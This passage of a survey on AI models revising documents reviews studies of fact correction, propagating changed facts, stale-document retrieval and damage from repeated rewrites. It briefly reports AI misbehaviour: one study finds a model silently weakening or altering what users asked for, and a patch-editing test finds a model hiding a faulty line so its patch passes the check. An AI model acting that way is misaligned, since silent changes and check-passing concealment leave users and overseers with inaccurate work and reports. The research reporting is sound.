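Correction fixed most of the real errors, but it also turned a fifth of the wrongly rejected claims into errors. GPT-5.4 was instructed to fix whatever the checker rejected, even when nothing was wrong. Correction had introduced 17 (35%) of the 49 real errors that the checker still rejected in the final answers.

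Those 49 errors occurred in only 1.7% of the answers, but the true share of answers with an error is probably well above that, because the figure leaves out wrong claims that the checker accepted. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts found five wrong, all small slips such as a threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. From this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, with a range of 95 to 963.

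Retrieved evidence can also mislead an editor when it is true. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a draft correctly stated that the TV series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988. The search returned a page advertising the show on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and RARR replaced NBC with MeTV.

Search tends to return a plausible replacement even when no correct one exists. *CiteAnchor* (2026) tested the repair of faulty citations, including some that had no correct source. GPT-5.6 Luna with web search withheld a correction in only 31.0% of those cases, so it usually offered a wrong source. A method with a stricter check withheld a correction in 92.4% of them, but it also proposed fewer corrections when a correct source existed (65.9%, against 85.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna).

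Contradictory evidence creates a similar problem. In *FactCorrector*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) describe a system that weighs all the passages for and against each claim before it asks a model for corrections. They gave it 100 true claims, each with both supporting and conflicting passages, so the right response was to change nothing. Another language model judged that the output kept the original meaning in 60% to 87% of cases, depending on which model made the corrections.

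People also reviewed 30 of FactCorrector's corrected texts and found that it had fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but fully preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones. Because the original texts contained more correct claims than wrong ones, it failed to fully preserve roughly three correct claims for every four errors it fixed.

### Correcting a draft without evidence

Asking a model to check its own draft without a new source takes less work. As Huang points out, the check draws on the same parametric memory as the draft. It can expose a contradiction or a missing step, but it can also preserve an error or introduce another.

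Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared correction from memory with correction from retrieved evidence. The table shows results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model. Each figure is the change in the share of supported claims, divided by the average of the shares before and after. On this scale, a fall from 90% to 55% is about −0.48.

| Evidence given to the editor | Reddit-style explanations | Biographies | History answers |
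|---|---|---|---|
| None, memory only | +0.21 | −0.28 | −0.49 |
| Passages found for the question | +0.33 | +0.48 | −0.03 |
| FactCorrector's evidence for each claim | +0.36 | +0.40 | 0.00 |

The history answers were already about 89% supported or better, so few claims needed correcting and many could be made worse. Revising from memory did less harm with the other three models. It improved the biographies for two of them, though revising with evidence improved them more. On the Reddit-style explanations, memory sometimes worked about as well as evidence, perhaps because the models had seen the original threads in training. The comparison somewhat favours FactCorrector because the scores came from its own checking method.

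Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, separated the effect of evidence from the effect of a second chance to answer. Qwen3-32B had to pick a candidate from a small table in which one important value was missing. The instructions forbade guessing, and the model could look up the value. In 33 of 512 responses, it gave a definite answer without looking it up. Bronder resumed from immediately after each of these answers with one of three tool responses, which differed by a single character.

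The model withdrew its answer in all 33 cases where the response contained evidence against it, and kept it in all 33 where the evidence supported it. It never withdrew its answer when the response contained no information, so the extra turn alone had no effect. In these artificial tasks, one value settled the question, but evidence about a real document is rarely so decisive. A second model, Gemma 4, looked up the value every time and so had no errors to correct.

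Some models fail to use even clear evidence. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models had a tool to test whether the links in their references worked. GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds. In its final responses, 7.5% of the links were dead, compared with 0.6% for GPT-5.1.

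A model may also miss an error in its own output that it would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured this gap, which it calls a blind spot, by inserting the same kinds of error into the model's own output and into text from someone else. The gap averaged 64.5% across the models tested and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Forcing the models to continue with the word "Wait" reduced the gap by 89.3% on average, which means many of them could already correct the errors but did not do so unprompted.

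Much of that test involved mathematics and logic, where a model can find a mistake by working through the problem again. Rereading the faulty museum article carefully could likewise catch its contradictory attendance claims, but it could not reveal what the new wing cost or that the 450,000 visitors came in 2025.

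## Carrying a changed fact through the document

Correcting one claim can make a document less consistent. The old museum article was out of date but consistent. The faulty revision updated the attendance figure but kept the sentence about never reaching a quarter of a million, which contradicted the new figure. Other sentences may depend on a figure through a rough description, such as "a mid-sized museum", or through a conclusion that somebody once drew from it, with nothing in the text to mark the connection.

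### Manuscripts with known dependencies

To count missed updates, an experimenter needs a complete list of the sentences that should change, and real documents don't come with one. For *EditPropBench*, Kruthof got the list by generating manuscripts from a graph of facts. In the graph, the number of documents in a dataset might determine whether the dataset counts as small, medium or large. A program writes a stiff manuscript about a machine-learning benchmark and records which facts each sentence depends on. GPT-5-mini then rewords the sentences, and a check confirms that the required values are still there. An edit then changes one fact, and the graph shows which sentences must also change.

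The test contains 122 edits to 89 manuscripts, with about 16 dependent sentences per edit. It measures three rates:

- Local edit success is the share of direct targets that correctly give the new value.
- Edit-ripple adherence is the share of required updates, the dependent sentences, that the model revised correctly.
- The collateral damage rate is the share of protected sentences that the model damaged.

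The dependent sentences fall into four kinds.

| Link to the changed fact | Example | Share of dependent sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the number | "215 paper-like documents" | 65% |
| Uses the standard label for it | "medium-scale" | 12% |
| Uses a paraphrase from a short fixed list | "of intermediate scope" | 9% |
| Describes it freely | "neither tiny nor sprawling" | 14% |

When one manuscript's corpus shrinks from 215 documents to 80, it also goes from medium-scale to small-scale. Kruthof lists four sentences that depend on the count and are wrong for 80 documents. One repeats the old number, one calls the benchmark "medium-scale", one calls it "neither tiny nor sprawling", and one describes experiments "spanning a few hundred items". An editor that replaced 215 with 80 everywhere would score 100% for direct edits and 0% for damage, but only 25% on these four updates. A reviewer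 who looked only at the highlighted changes would miss the other three sentences.

### How many updates the models made

Language models handled repeated numbers and standard labels almost perfectly. Their performance varied much more on paraphrases and free descriptions, which Kruthof calls the hard sentences. When rewriting the whole manuscript, five systems correctly revised between 14.8% and 70.5% of the 461 hard cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest.

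When Opus failed, it usually left the sentence unchanged or changed only its style. For example, in a manuscript whose dataset grew from 90 documents to 195, it kept the phrase "limited to a focused handful of items". The scoring also counted 17 cases as failures in which Opus had correctly deleted the sentence. Counting those as successes would raise its result to about 74%.

Asking Opus to write a short plan before revising lowered its score on the hard sentences from 70.5% to 55.5%. Excluding deletions, it had correctly revised 314 hard sentences without a plan. With a plan, it got 106 of those wrong and correctly revised only 34 that it had previously got wrong. Fewer than 1% of the easy sentences went from right to wrong. GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern. The plan may have left out sentences that needed changing, or the model may have become less likely to change anything the plan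 didn't mention. Kruthof's analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, and a better plan might not have the same effect.

Simple find-and-replace scored zero on the hard sentences because Kruthof defined them as the ones it can't solve. On a second set of manuscripts that mixed easy and hard sentences, it made 75% of the required updates, while four language-model systems made between 77.3% and 90.4%. The lowest score came from Claude Haiku 4.5 when it returned only the sentences it had rewritten. A model can therefore get a respectable overall score while missing many of the updates that a person would also find hard to spot.

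### How far the results apply to real papers

To check whether real papers contain this kind of wording, Kruthof audited 199 papers from April 2026 that introduced language-processing datasets or benchmarks. GPT-5-mini looked for paragraphs in which a number supports a description, such as a dataset size behind the phrase "large-scale". It found them in 74 papers, or 37.2%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Such wording is evidently common in these papers, but the audit didn't measure how often an edit would make it false. Some edits wouldn't, because a dataset can lose a tenth of its items and still be "large-scale".

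To test whether the scoring could be gamed, Kruthof ran programs that returned the manuscript unchanged, returned nothing, or added vague hedges without changing any facts. None earned undue credit for updates. The scoring depends heavily on a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which approved 295 of Opus's 325 successes after simple text matching missed them. The judge and the best editor come from the same company, but replacing the judge with a Llama model did not change the ranking of the systems it rescored.

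Kruthof, the paper's only author, and an outside volunteer also rated 64 revised sentences. On the hard sentences, the volunteer and the judge agreed closely about whether a revision stated the new fact, with a kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But Kruthof and the volunteer had a kappa slightly below zero on whether a sentence should have changed at all. Kappa can be that low when raters give almost every sentence the same label, so this may not mean much. Still, the labels themselves have little independent support.

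Some of the labels are debatable. "A focused handful of items" was already an odd description of 90 documents. In another failure, the number of models in an experiment rose from four to seven, and Opus kept the phrase "restricted coverage of the model space", which many readers would still accept for seven models. Some of the missing 30% probably consists of similarly debatable cases. The tests are good evidence that editor models overlook indirect consequences of a change, but the exact percentages depend on these synthetic manuscripts and on one person's judgment of what had become stale.

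Kikuta (2026), in *What Else Needs Fixing?*, found the same tendency when models revised itineraries, invoices, project schedules and similar records that they had built up with a user in conversation. When the user asked for one local change, the six models tested made exactly the right set of changes in 68.3% to 93.0% of cases, and most of their errors were missed updates rather than unnecessary ones. These records have definite values instead of vague descriptions, so there is less room to dispute the labels.

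### Helping a model find what depends on a change

One remedy is to map the dependencies between passages before editing. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a document into a graph. The graph links two passages if one refers to the other by name ("Theorem 2"), would be incomplete without it, or contains it, or if the two discuss similar subjects. For each edit, the system gives the editor model the target passage and the passages linked to it, up to a token limit. It then checks the result for broken references and inconsistent terms.

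Across six models and 1,900 test cases, the graph-based method raised the share of edits that kept the document consistent from 56.6% to 76.5%. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the models without the graph were given the whole document but could change only the target section. Removing only the dependency links from the full system lowered consistency to 62.5%, so the links seem to account for about 14 points. The method did worst at moving and renumbering sections, where consistency was 54%.

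LEDGER's consistency score covers references, terminology and headings, but not whether the claims are still true. A paper that described 80 documents as "a few hundred items" could pass. The graph might also miss the museum's "never" sentence, because it makes sense without the yearly visitor figure. Only a link between similar subjects would connect the two, and the system gives that type of link the lowest priority.

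A model can also miss a dependency because the document doesn't explain it. In Kikuta's test, Qwen3.5-122B made all the right changes in 81.7% of cases when given only the finished record, and in 90.3% when also given the conversation that produced it. A museum report might give a staffing figure without mentioning that it depends on the number of visitors. If the number of visitors changes, a model given only the report would have no indication that the staffing figure needs recalculating.

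Kikuta also compared ways of using more computation on a revision. Asking a model to reconsider its changes four times raised the share of fully correct records by 0.5 to 8.2 points, depending on the model. Generating four separate revisions and having the model choose one raised it by 3.3 to 12.5 points with the same number of calls. Combining the attempts worked less well. Keeping only the changes that appeared in all five attempts lowered the score by 13 to 21 points because it discarded correct updates that only some attempts had found. Keeping every change that appeared in any attempt added many unnecessary edits.

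### Stale claims in other documents

A changed fact may also appear in documents that nobody is editing. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) took 700 random facts from English Wikipedia and searched the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. Their system flagged 44 of the facts, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the 700. The true share is probably higher because the system can miss contradictions. Some contradictions come from outdated information, and others from ordinary mistakes or from editors not knowing what related articles contain.

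Finding such contradictions automatically is still difficult. On a harder set of facts, the best system ranked a contradicted fact above an uncontradicted one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was more useful as an assistant, helping eight experienced Wikipedia editors find 64.7% more contradictions in the same time than they did with search engines and chatbots of their choice. *LegalWiz* (2025), a study that planted contradictions in legal documents, also reports that contradictions between documents are harder to detect than those within one. A contradiction shows only that at least one of the two claims is wrong, not which one is out of date. Searching for contradictions will also miss an old figure that every article still repeats.

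An outdated document left in a collection can cause a model to give wrong answers to questions it would otherwise answer correctly. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance, law, software or platform rules had changed. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without any document, but got 74 of those 83 wrong after it received one outdated document.

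The experimenters showed four open models the same old recommendation with two different current dates, one from when it still applied and one from after its replacement, and the models' answers changed only modestly. When the prompt included the date the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The smaller models improved less. A note that a claim "applied until May 2026" therefore seems much more useful than the date of the document it came from.

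ERASE, a system from Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, keeps this kind of record. Ordinary retrieval adds each new document to a collection and leaves the old ones alone. ERASE stores separate facts, each with the dates on which it was known to be true or false, and revises them whenever a document arrives:

1. It retrieves the stored facts most similar to the new document.
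2. A language model decides whether the document supports each fact, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. The model rewrites a contradicted fact if it can, and otherwise marks it as false from that date.
3. The model extracts new facts from the document and adds them.

For example, given an article about the death of Queen Elizabeth II, the system can change the stored fact about Scotland's head of state to King Charles III. It can also keep the part of a fact that is still true. If the stored fact is that Mary and Bob work at UPS and Mary loses her job, the updated fact is that Bob works there.

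Li and colleagues tested ERASE on questions about a stream of news articles and about conversations in which people's circumstances changed. Where the text stated each change directly, ERASE beat ordinary retrieval by 7 to 13 percentage points with Mixtral-8x7B and by 6 to 10 with Llama-3-8B. Adding ERASE to Self-RAG, a method in which the model evaluates what it has retrieved, also raised accuracy on the news questions from 36.8% to 47.9%.

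The table shows accuracy on conversation questions whose answers had changed at least twice. In the "inferred" rows, the model had to work out some changes for itself, such as Bob getting new coworkers when he moves to Google.

| Model and type of change | Ordinary retrieval | Separate facts, never revised | ERASE | Whole conversation in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, stated | 50.9% | 52.7% | 57.9% | 75.7% |
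| Mixtral, inferred | 20.0% | 30.2% | 27.2% | 54.3% |
| Llama, stated | 55.2% | 62.0% | 65.2% | not tested |
| Llama, inferred | 26.8% | 32.1% | 31.7% | not tested |

Some of the gain came from splitting documents into facts rather than from revising those facts. When the changes were stated explicitly, splitting accounted for about seven points of Llama's ten-point gain. Revising the facts did not help when the model had to infer the changes, the same weakness that *EditPropBench* finds within a single document. ERASE also did slightly worse than ordinary retrieval on conversation questions whose answers had never changed, because extracting facts loses some detail.

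In a small sample of errors on news, ERASE usually failed because it never retrieved the fact that needed rewriting. It looks for similar text, but a fact can become outdated without resembling the news that changed it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it should change the assistant's advice about commuting.

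Better retrieval would solve only part of this problem. Chao and colleagues tested 400 such conflicts, mostly by giving models the dialogue history directly. They asked whether the old fact still held, made requests that wrongly assumed it did, and made ordinary requests that depended on the new situation. The best model handled 55.2% of these correctly. Models often found the newer message but still acted on the old one.

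ERASE found no invented facts in its sample of errors, but it warns that mistakes could accumulate over many thousands of revisions. A wrong rewrite replaces the correct entry, and the model may then use the wrong version to revise other entries.

### Reasoning from an updated fact

To propagate a change, a model has to draw conclusions from the new fact, even if its parametric memory still holds the old one. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACK, a test of this with 1,500 questions split equally between chains of facts from Wikidata, programming tasks and mathematics. A typical Wikidata question is where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. If the model's memory still has Rishi Sunak as prime minister, the model has to replace him with Keir Starmer before it can identify the spouse.

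Feng and colleagues first asked each model ten times about each fact a question required, to find the facts it didn't know. They then compared its answers to the full question with and without those facts in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of responses that reached the right answer and used all the required facts in the reasoning.

| Model | Fact chains, without | Fact chains, with | Programming, without | Programming, with | Mathematics, without | Mathematics, with |
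|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 18.1 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5 | 83.6 | 17.4 | 18.3 | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3 | 77.7 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | 70.8 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 79.3 | 86.4 |

Supplying the facts helped the Qwen and GPT models a great deal with the chains, but hardly helped Llama. It made little difference to programming for any of them. When the facts went into the prompt, the falls in this table were within the margin of error, although the paper's abstract emphasises that updated facts can make performance worse. The larger falls came from other methods, such as having a small model reason at length. With that method, Qwen-3 1.7B's score on mathematics dropped from 48.3% to 7.1%, but its share of correct answers rose from 58.6% to 75.6%, apparently because it solved more problems without going through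 the listed steps.

Adding irrelevant facts hurt some models. When the prompt also contained the missing facts from hundreds of other questions, Qwen-3 1.7B's score on the chains fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, and Qwen-3 8B's from 77.7% to 51.5%. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. These drops measure distraction rather than any harm from knowing more about the subject, but they are still a reason not to give a small editor model many news items when only one affects the document.

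A correct conclusion doesn't show that the model updated the reasoning behind it. Without the supplied facts, GPT-4.1-mini answered 49.8% of the chains correctly but used all the right facts in only 22.9%. Feng and colleagues point out that a model that starts from a former president can still give the right birthplace for the current president's spouse if both presidents' spouses come from the same place. Similarly, a revised document can state a true conclusion but keep an outdated explanation for it. A model can also use the right facts and still get the wrong result. On the programming tasks, the reasoning model o4-mini used all the required facts in 77.0% of its responses, but only 40.6% also produced a working program.

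## Leaving the rest intact over repeated revisions

An editor model can also change too much, because any sentence it regenerates may come out different. Suppose a model reproduces each sentence correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. A single rewrite of a 200-sentence document then has an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of damaging at least one sentence. After 20 rewrites, the chance is 98%, and about four sentences are damaged on average.

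The damage lasts because each revision starts from the one before. If the third version of the museum article gives the opening year as 1989 instead of 1998, nothing in that version shows that the year is wrong. The model writing the fourth version should keep sentences that the evidence doesn't affect, so it will preserve the wrong year even if it makes no further mistakes.

### Research agents revising their own reports

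Chen and colleagues measured this kind of damage with a test called Mr Dre. They tested five research agents, systems in which a language model searches the web and writes a long report with citations. The agents answered up to 266 questions and then revised their reports. Each question came with a list of points that a good report should cover.

The agents received one of three kinds of feedback. Content requests were for something the report had failed to cover, and format requests were for a change of layout or style, such as a glossary. Self-reflection feedback was only an instruction to reflect on the report and revise it. A language model wrote the content and format requests to sound like a user's.

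This feedback is a content request, which names what is missing but supplies no new evidence, so the agent has to find the evidence itself. Since the facts have not changed, nearly everything already in the report should stay.

Chen and colleagues used three measures of damage:

- The break rate is the share of points the report already covered, fully or partly, that the revision covers less well.
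- Citation faithfulness is the share of claims with a citation that the cited pages support.
- Claim groundedness is the share of all claims, with or without a citation, that the cited pages support.

Suppose a report makes 60 claims and cites sources for 40 of them, and the cited pages support 30. Its citation faithfulness is 75% (30 of 40) and its claim groundedness is 50% (30 of 60). If a revision removes the citations from ten of the supported claims, the scores fall to 67% (20 of 30) and 33% (20 of 60), although every claim is as true as before. A drop in these scores can therefore reflect missing citations rather than lower accuracy.

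The agents made over 90% of the requested changes in almost every setting. The table gives their break rates, in percent.

| Agent | Self-reflection | Content request | Format request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 14.9 | 29.7 | 14.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 20.5 | 34.3 | 27.8 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 8.5 | 38.6 | 23.9 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 9.9 | 31.5 | 23.2 |
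| DR Tulu | 11.4 | 23.5 | 14.0 |

Averaged over the three kinds of feedback, break rates ranged from 16% for DR Tulu to 28% for Perplexity's agent. If a revision adds one point to a report that covers ten but weakens its coverage of three of them, the report is worse overall. After content requests, total coverage fell for every agent except DR Tulu, whose results were mixed.

Format requests should not have affected the content. In one example, a user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir, and the agent dropped a paragraph about the company's move into public markets. It also described Palantir's software as linking "financial records, and travel logs", details that were not in the original passage.

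A language model judged the coverage, so some of the breaks could be scoring errors. Two of the researchers checked its verdicts on 30 of the broken points, before and after revision, and agreed with about 96% of them. Most of the breaks therefore seem to be real.

### What happened to the citations

The next table gives citation faithfulness and then claim groundedness, averaged over the three sets of questions. The first column of results has the original scores in percent, and the others show the change in percentage points. The table omits Tongyi's agent, whose training did not cover citations.

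| Agent | First report | Self-reflection | Content request | Format request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 69.1 / 34.6 | −6.6 / −6.0 | −14.5 / −9.6 | −14.4 / −9.5 |
| Perplexity | 74.5 / 61.8 | −61.3 / −53.7 | −19.5 / −15.2 | −33.8 / −29.5 |
| LangChain | 76.4 / 45.9 | −5.5 / −5.3 | −6.9 / −11.6 | −3.6 / −8.9 |
| DR Tulu | 69.0 / 52.5 | −4.1 / −1.2 | −4.8 / −3.7 | −2.3 / +0.8 |

The losses had different causes. Perplexity's agent had such large losses because 68% of its reports had no citations after self-reflection. LangChain's agent responded to self-reflection by adding about 11 claims per report, but the number of supported claims rose by fewer than two. After content requests, DR Tulu's reports gained almost four citations on average but had slightly fewer supported claims.

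All these agents could search the web, so a lack of access to evidence doesn't explain the losses. Search can find a source for a new claim, but it doesn't keep an old claim attached to its source. The agent has to copy the citation along with the claim, and check the source again if it rewords the claim. Retrieval had helped produce the first reports, and the revisions lost part of that benefit.

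### Four rounds, and two attempted remedies

Chen and colleagues also had the agents take their reports on 75 of the questions through up to four versions, with a new content request each time. They compared each agent's coverage with that of an ideal agent that made every requested change and broke nothing. By the fourth version, OpenAI's agent was 9 points short of the ideal and Perplexity's was 26. Three of the agents broke less in later rounds, with their average break rate falling from 33% to 21%, but citation faithfulness and groundedness kept declining for all the agents that cite sources.

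The agents also undid their own earlier corrections. Perplexity's agent made 90% of the requested changes in the second version, but by the fourth only 66% of all the changes requested so far were still in place, even though the earlier requests remained in its input.

Two remedies worked for content but not for citations. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan, with an instruction to change nothing else. In the second, a separate model, Qwen3-30B, made the revision and could run up to ten web searches. The table shows the results after one content request, with changes in percentage points.

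| Agent | Remedy | Break rate | Change in coverage | Change in citation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | none | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI | edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI | separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu | none | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu | edit plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu | separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

The separate reviser cut the break rate by nearly two thirds, and its reports covered more than the originals. But it damaged the citations more than the agents did when they revised their own work, possibly because it received the finished report without the source pages and would have had to reopen them to check a reworded claim. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. With format requests, both remedies left break rates between 12% and 17%.

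The edit plan's effect on content contrasts with *EditPropBench*, where planning made Claude Opus 4.7 miss more of the indirect updates. Both results would make sense if a plan narrows what a model changes, which would protect unrelated text but also leave stale claims in place when the plan doesn't list them.

Asking for several changes at once also seems to help. When content requests contained more points, break rates were lower and coverage improved more. Someone with five small updates may therefore do better to give them to the model together than in five separate revisions.

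### Twenty edits in a row

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) studied longer chains of edits. Its test, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. The test uses edits that another instruction can reverse. For example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so the researchers didn't have to write a correct answer for every edit.

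Each edit took place in a new session, where the model saw the current files but not the original or the earlier instructions. After ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, a program compared the final document with the original. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison for each field. The recipe comparison ignores a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but penalises a change to 800 g.

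The table gives similarity to the original, in percent, for seven of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

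The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would have been a poor guide to longer runs. In a chain extended to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 fell to 58.7%.

Most of the 25% average loss came from occasional large failures, in which a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points, rather than from slow loss in a typical document. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one such failure, and these failures accounted for more than 80% of each model's total loss. Many runs stayed fairly close to the original. The earlier calculation with independent errors is therefore too simple.

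When weaker models damaged a document, they mostly deleted content, while the strongest models mostly introduced errors into it. A reader may notice that a recipe has lost an ingredient, but a wrong quantity is easier to miss.

### Longer documents, irrelevant files and tools

Longer documents degraded more. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens, 79.0% at 4,000 and 59.9% at 10,000. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20.

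The prompts also included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the edits did not require. Removing these files raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two interactions but by 6.3 points after 20. Three other GPT models gained about 3 to 8 points at the end. Retrieval can bring in similar material when a search returns pages on the document's subject that don't call for changes to it. This material may do little visible harm in one revision but still add to the damage over many.

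Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read files, write files and run code. A model could use code to change a few lines and leave the others alone. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of 6 points after 20 interactions. GPT-5.4 lost only 3 points, from 71.5% to 68.3%.

This is weak evidence against targeted editing, because the models often didn't edit that way. GPT-4.1 used code alone for 10% of its edits and wrote out the files itself for 75%. Even GPT-5.4 wrote them out slightly more often than it used code. Using the tools also made the models read two to five times as many tokens. The system was basic, and the researchers excluded tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet.

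### How far the simulation applies to revision

The edits in DELEGATE-52 transform a document without adding new evidence, and each round trip aims to recover the original content. Splitting a ledger and merging it again also touches every entry, whereas a news report about a museum may require changes to three sentences. Laban and colleagues found that such restructuring was harder than local changes, so a chain of ordinary updates would probably do less damage than their figures suggest. However, none of their edits required a model to judge which claims were out of date, which is another source of error in real revision.

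The round trips can also hide mistakes, because a model that only half completes the first edit has less to undo in the second. Another language model judged about one in six steps to be only partly complete, so the scores may somewhat overstate how well the models did. The models rarely refused outright, and they at least partly attempted about 94% of the instructions.

After the paper drew discussion, Microsoft published a clarification. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and points out that commercial systems can limit the damage with verification and specialised tools. This is a fair objection to treating the 25% as a forecast for everyday use, but the clarification gives no measurements of those systems, so it doesn't show how much damage they prevent. It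 also notes that Python code lost less than 1% on average, so the problem varies greatly with the type of document.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, and they may well do better. Laban and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 released 16 months apart, and the score after 20 interactions rose from 14.7% for the older model to 71.5% for the newer one. Chen and colleagues still found a break rate of 19.1% after content requests when they tested a stronger OpenAI agent, based on o3, but they used only ten questions, which is too few for a precise figure. Current models also still make unannounced changes of another kind. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered what the user had asked for in 42.8% of business drafting tasks.

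### Small changes of meaning

A rewritten sentence can keep every name and number and still make a different claim. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether models preserve the certainty of a sentence when they paraphrase it. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for an X-ray finding. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease.

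Five models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared the certainty of each original with its paraphrase. It found a change in 37.5% to 64.0% of the scientific findings and 24.3% to 38.3% of the radiology sentences, depending on the paraphrasing model. Most models raised a claim's certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. By contrast, Zahraei and colleagues found that models weakened claims when summarising health misinformation.

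When a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output, changes in certainty accumulated in the medical sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of these sentences more certain after one pass and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, most of the changes came in the first pass. Prompts intended to preserve certainty reduced these changes but didn't eliminate them.

These rates are approximate because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. The judge matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did, but only moderately well. The models also had instructions to paraphrase, while a model revising a document should leave unaffected sentences alone. The risk arises in revision when a model rewrites the whole document and rewords sentences it could have copied.

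*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that small changes in wording, meaning and fact can accumulate when language models repeatedly translate English texts into other languages and back. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found that language models improved the weakest scientific abstracts but made high-quality ones worse. Its scores measured qualities such as sentence structure and coherence, not accuracy, but the result is a reason not to let a model polish good text while it updates a fact.

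### Rewriting everything, one section or a few lines

One way to protect unaffected text is to keep the model from rewriting it. The model can return just one section, or a patch that replaces a few lines or a phrase, instead of the whole document. A program then inserts the new text and leaves everything else unchanged.

DELEGATE-52 offers indirect support for this approach. Lengthening the document from 4,000 to 10,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 19 points after 20 interactions, while adding 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of irrelevant files lowered it by about 6. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, but text the model had to reproduce seems to have done more harm than text it only had to read. If so, it is safe to put the whole document in the model's prompt, as long as the model writes only the part that needs changing.

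Rewriting by section, as Martin and Van Durme's method does, protects every section that receives no new claims. In a section that does receive them, the model can still alter the other sentences. Patches protect more of the text, but a model can choose the wrong lines or write a patch that the program can't apply.

*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) tested patches on 24 short scientific manuscripts, each with one of eight deliberate faults, such as a false citation or an unmatched bracket. Qwen3.7-plus received the manuscript, with its lines numbered, and a short description of the fault, and had to replace a range of no more than 40 lines. A program accepted the patch only if the document compiled into a readable PDF without errors and the citations and experimental figures matched the records.

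The model wrote a usable patch in 144 of the 192 cases. The other 48 all failed because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format did not allow. After a one-line addition to the prompt, the program accepted every patch. However, the share of accepted patches that fully removed the fault fell from 93.8% to 84.9%, because the model now sometimes hid a faulty line instead of removing it.

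Even the patches did not always preserve unrelated text. Each manuscript contained an unrelated sentence about the number of layers in a model, and 8 of the 144 accepted patches changed or removed it. A patch leaves text intact only outside the lines it replaces, and the model chooses those lines.

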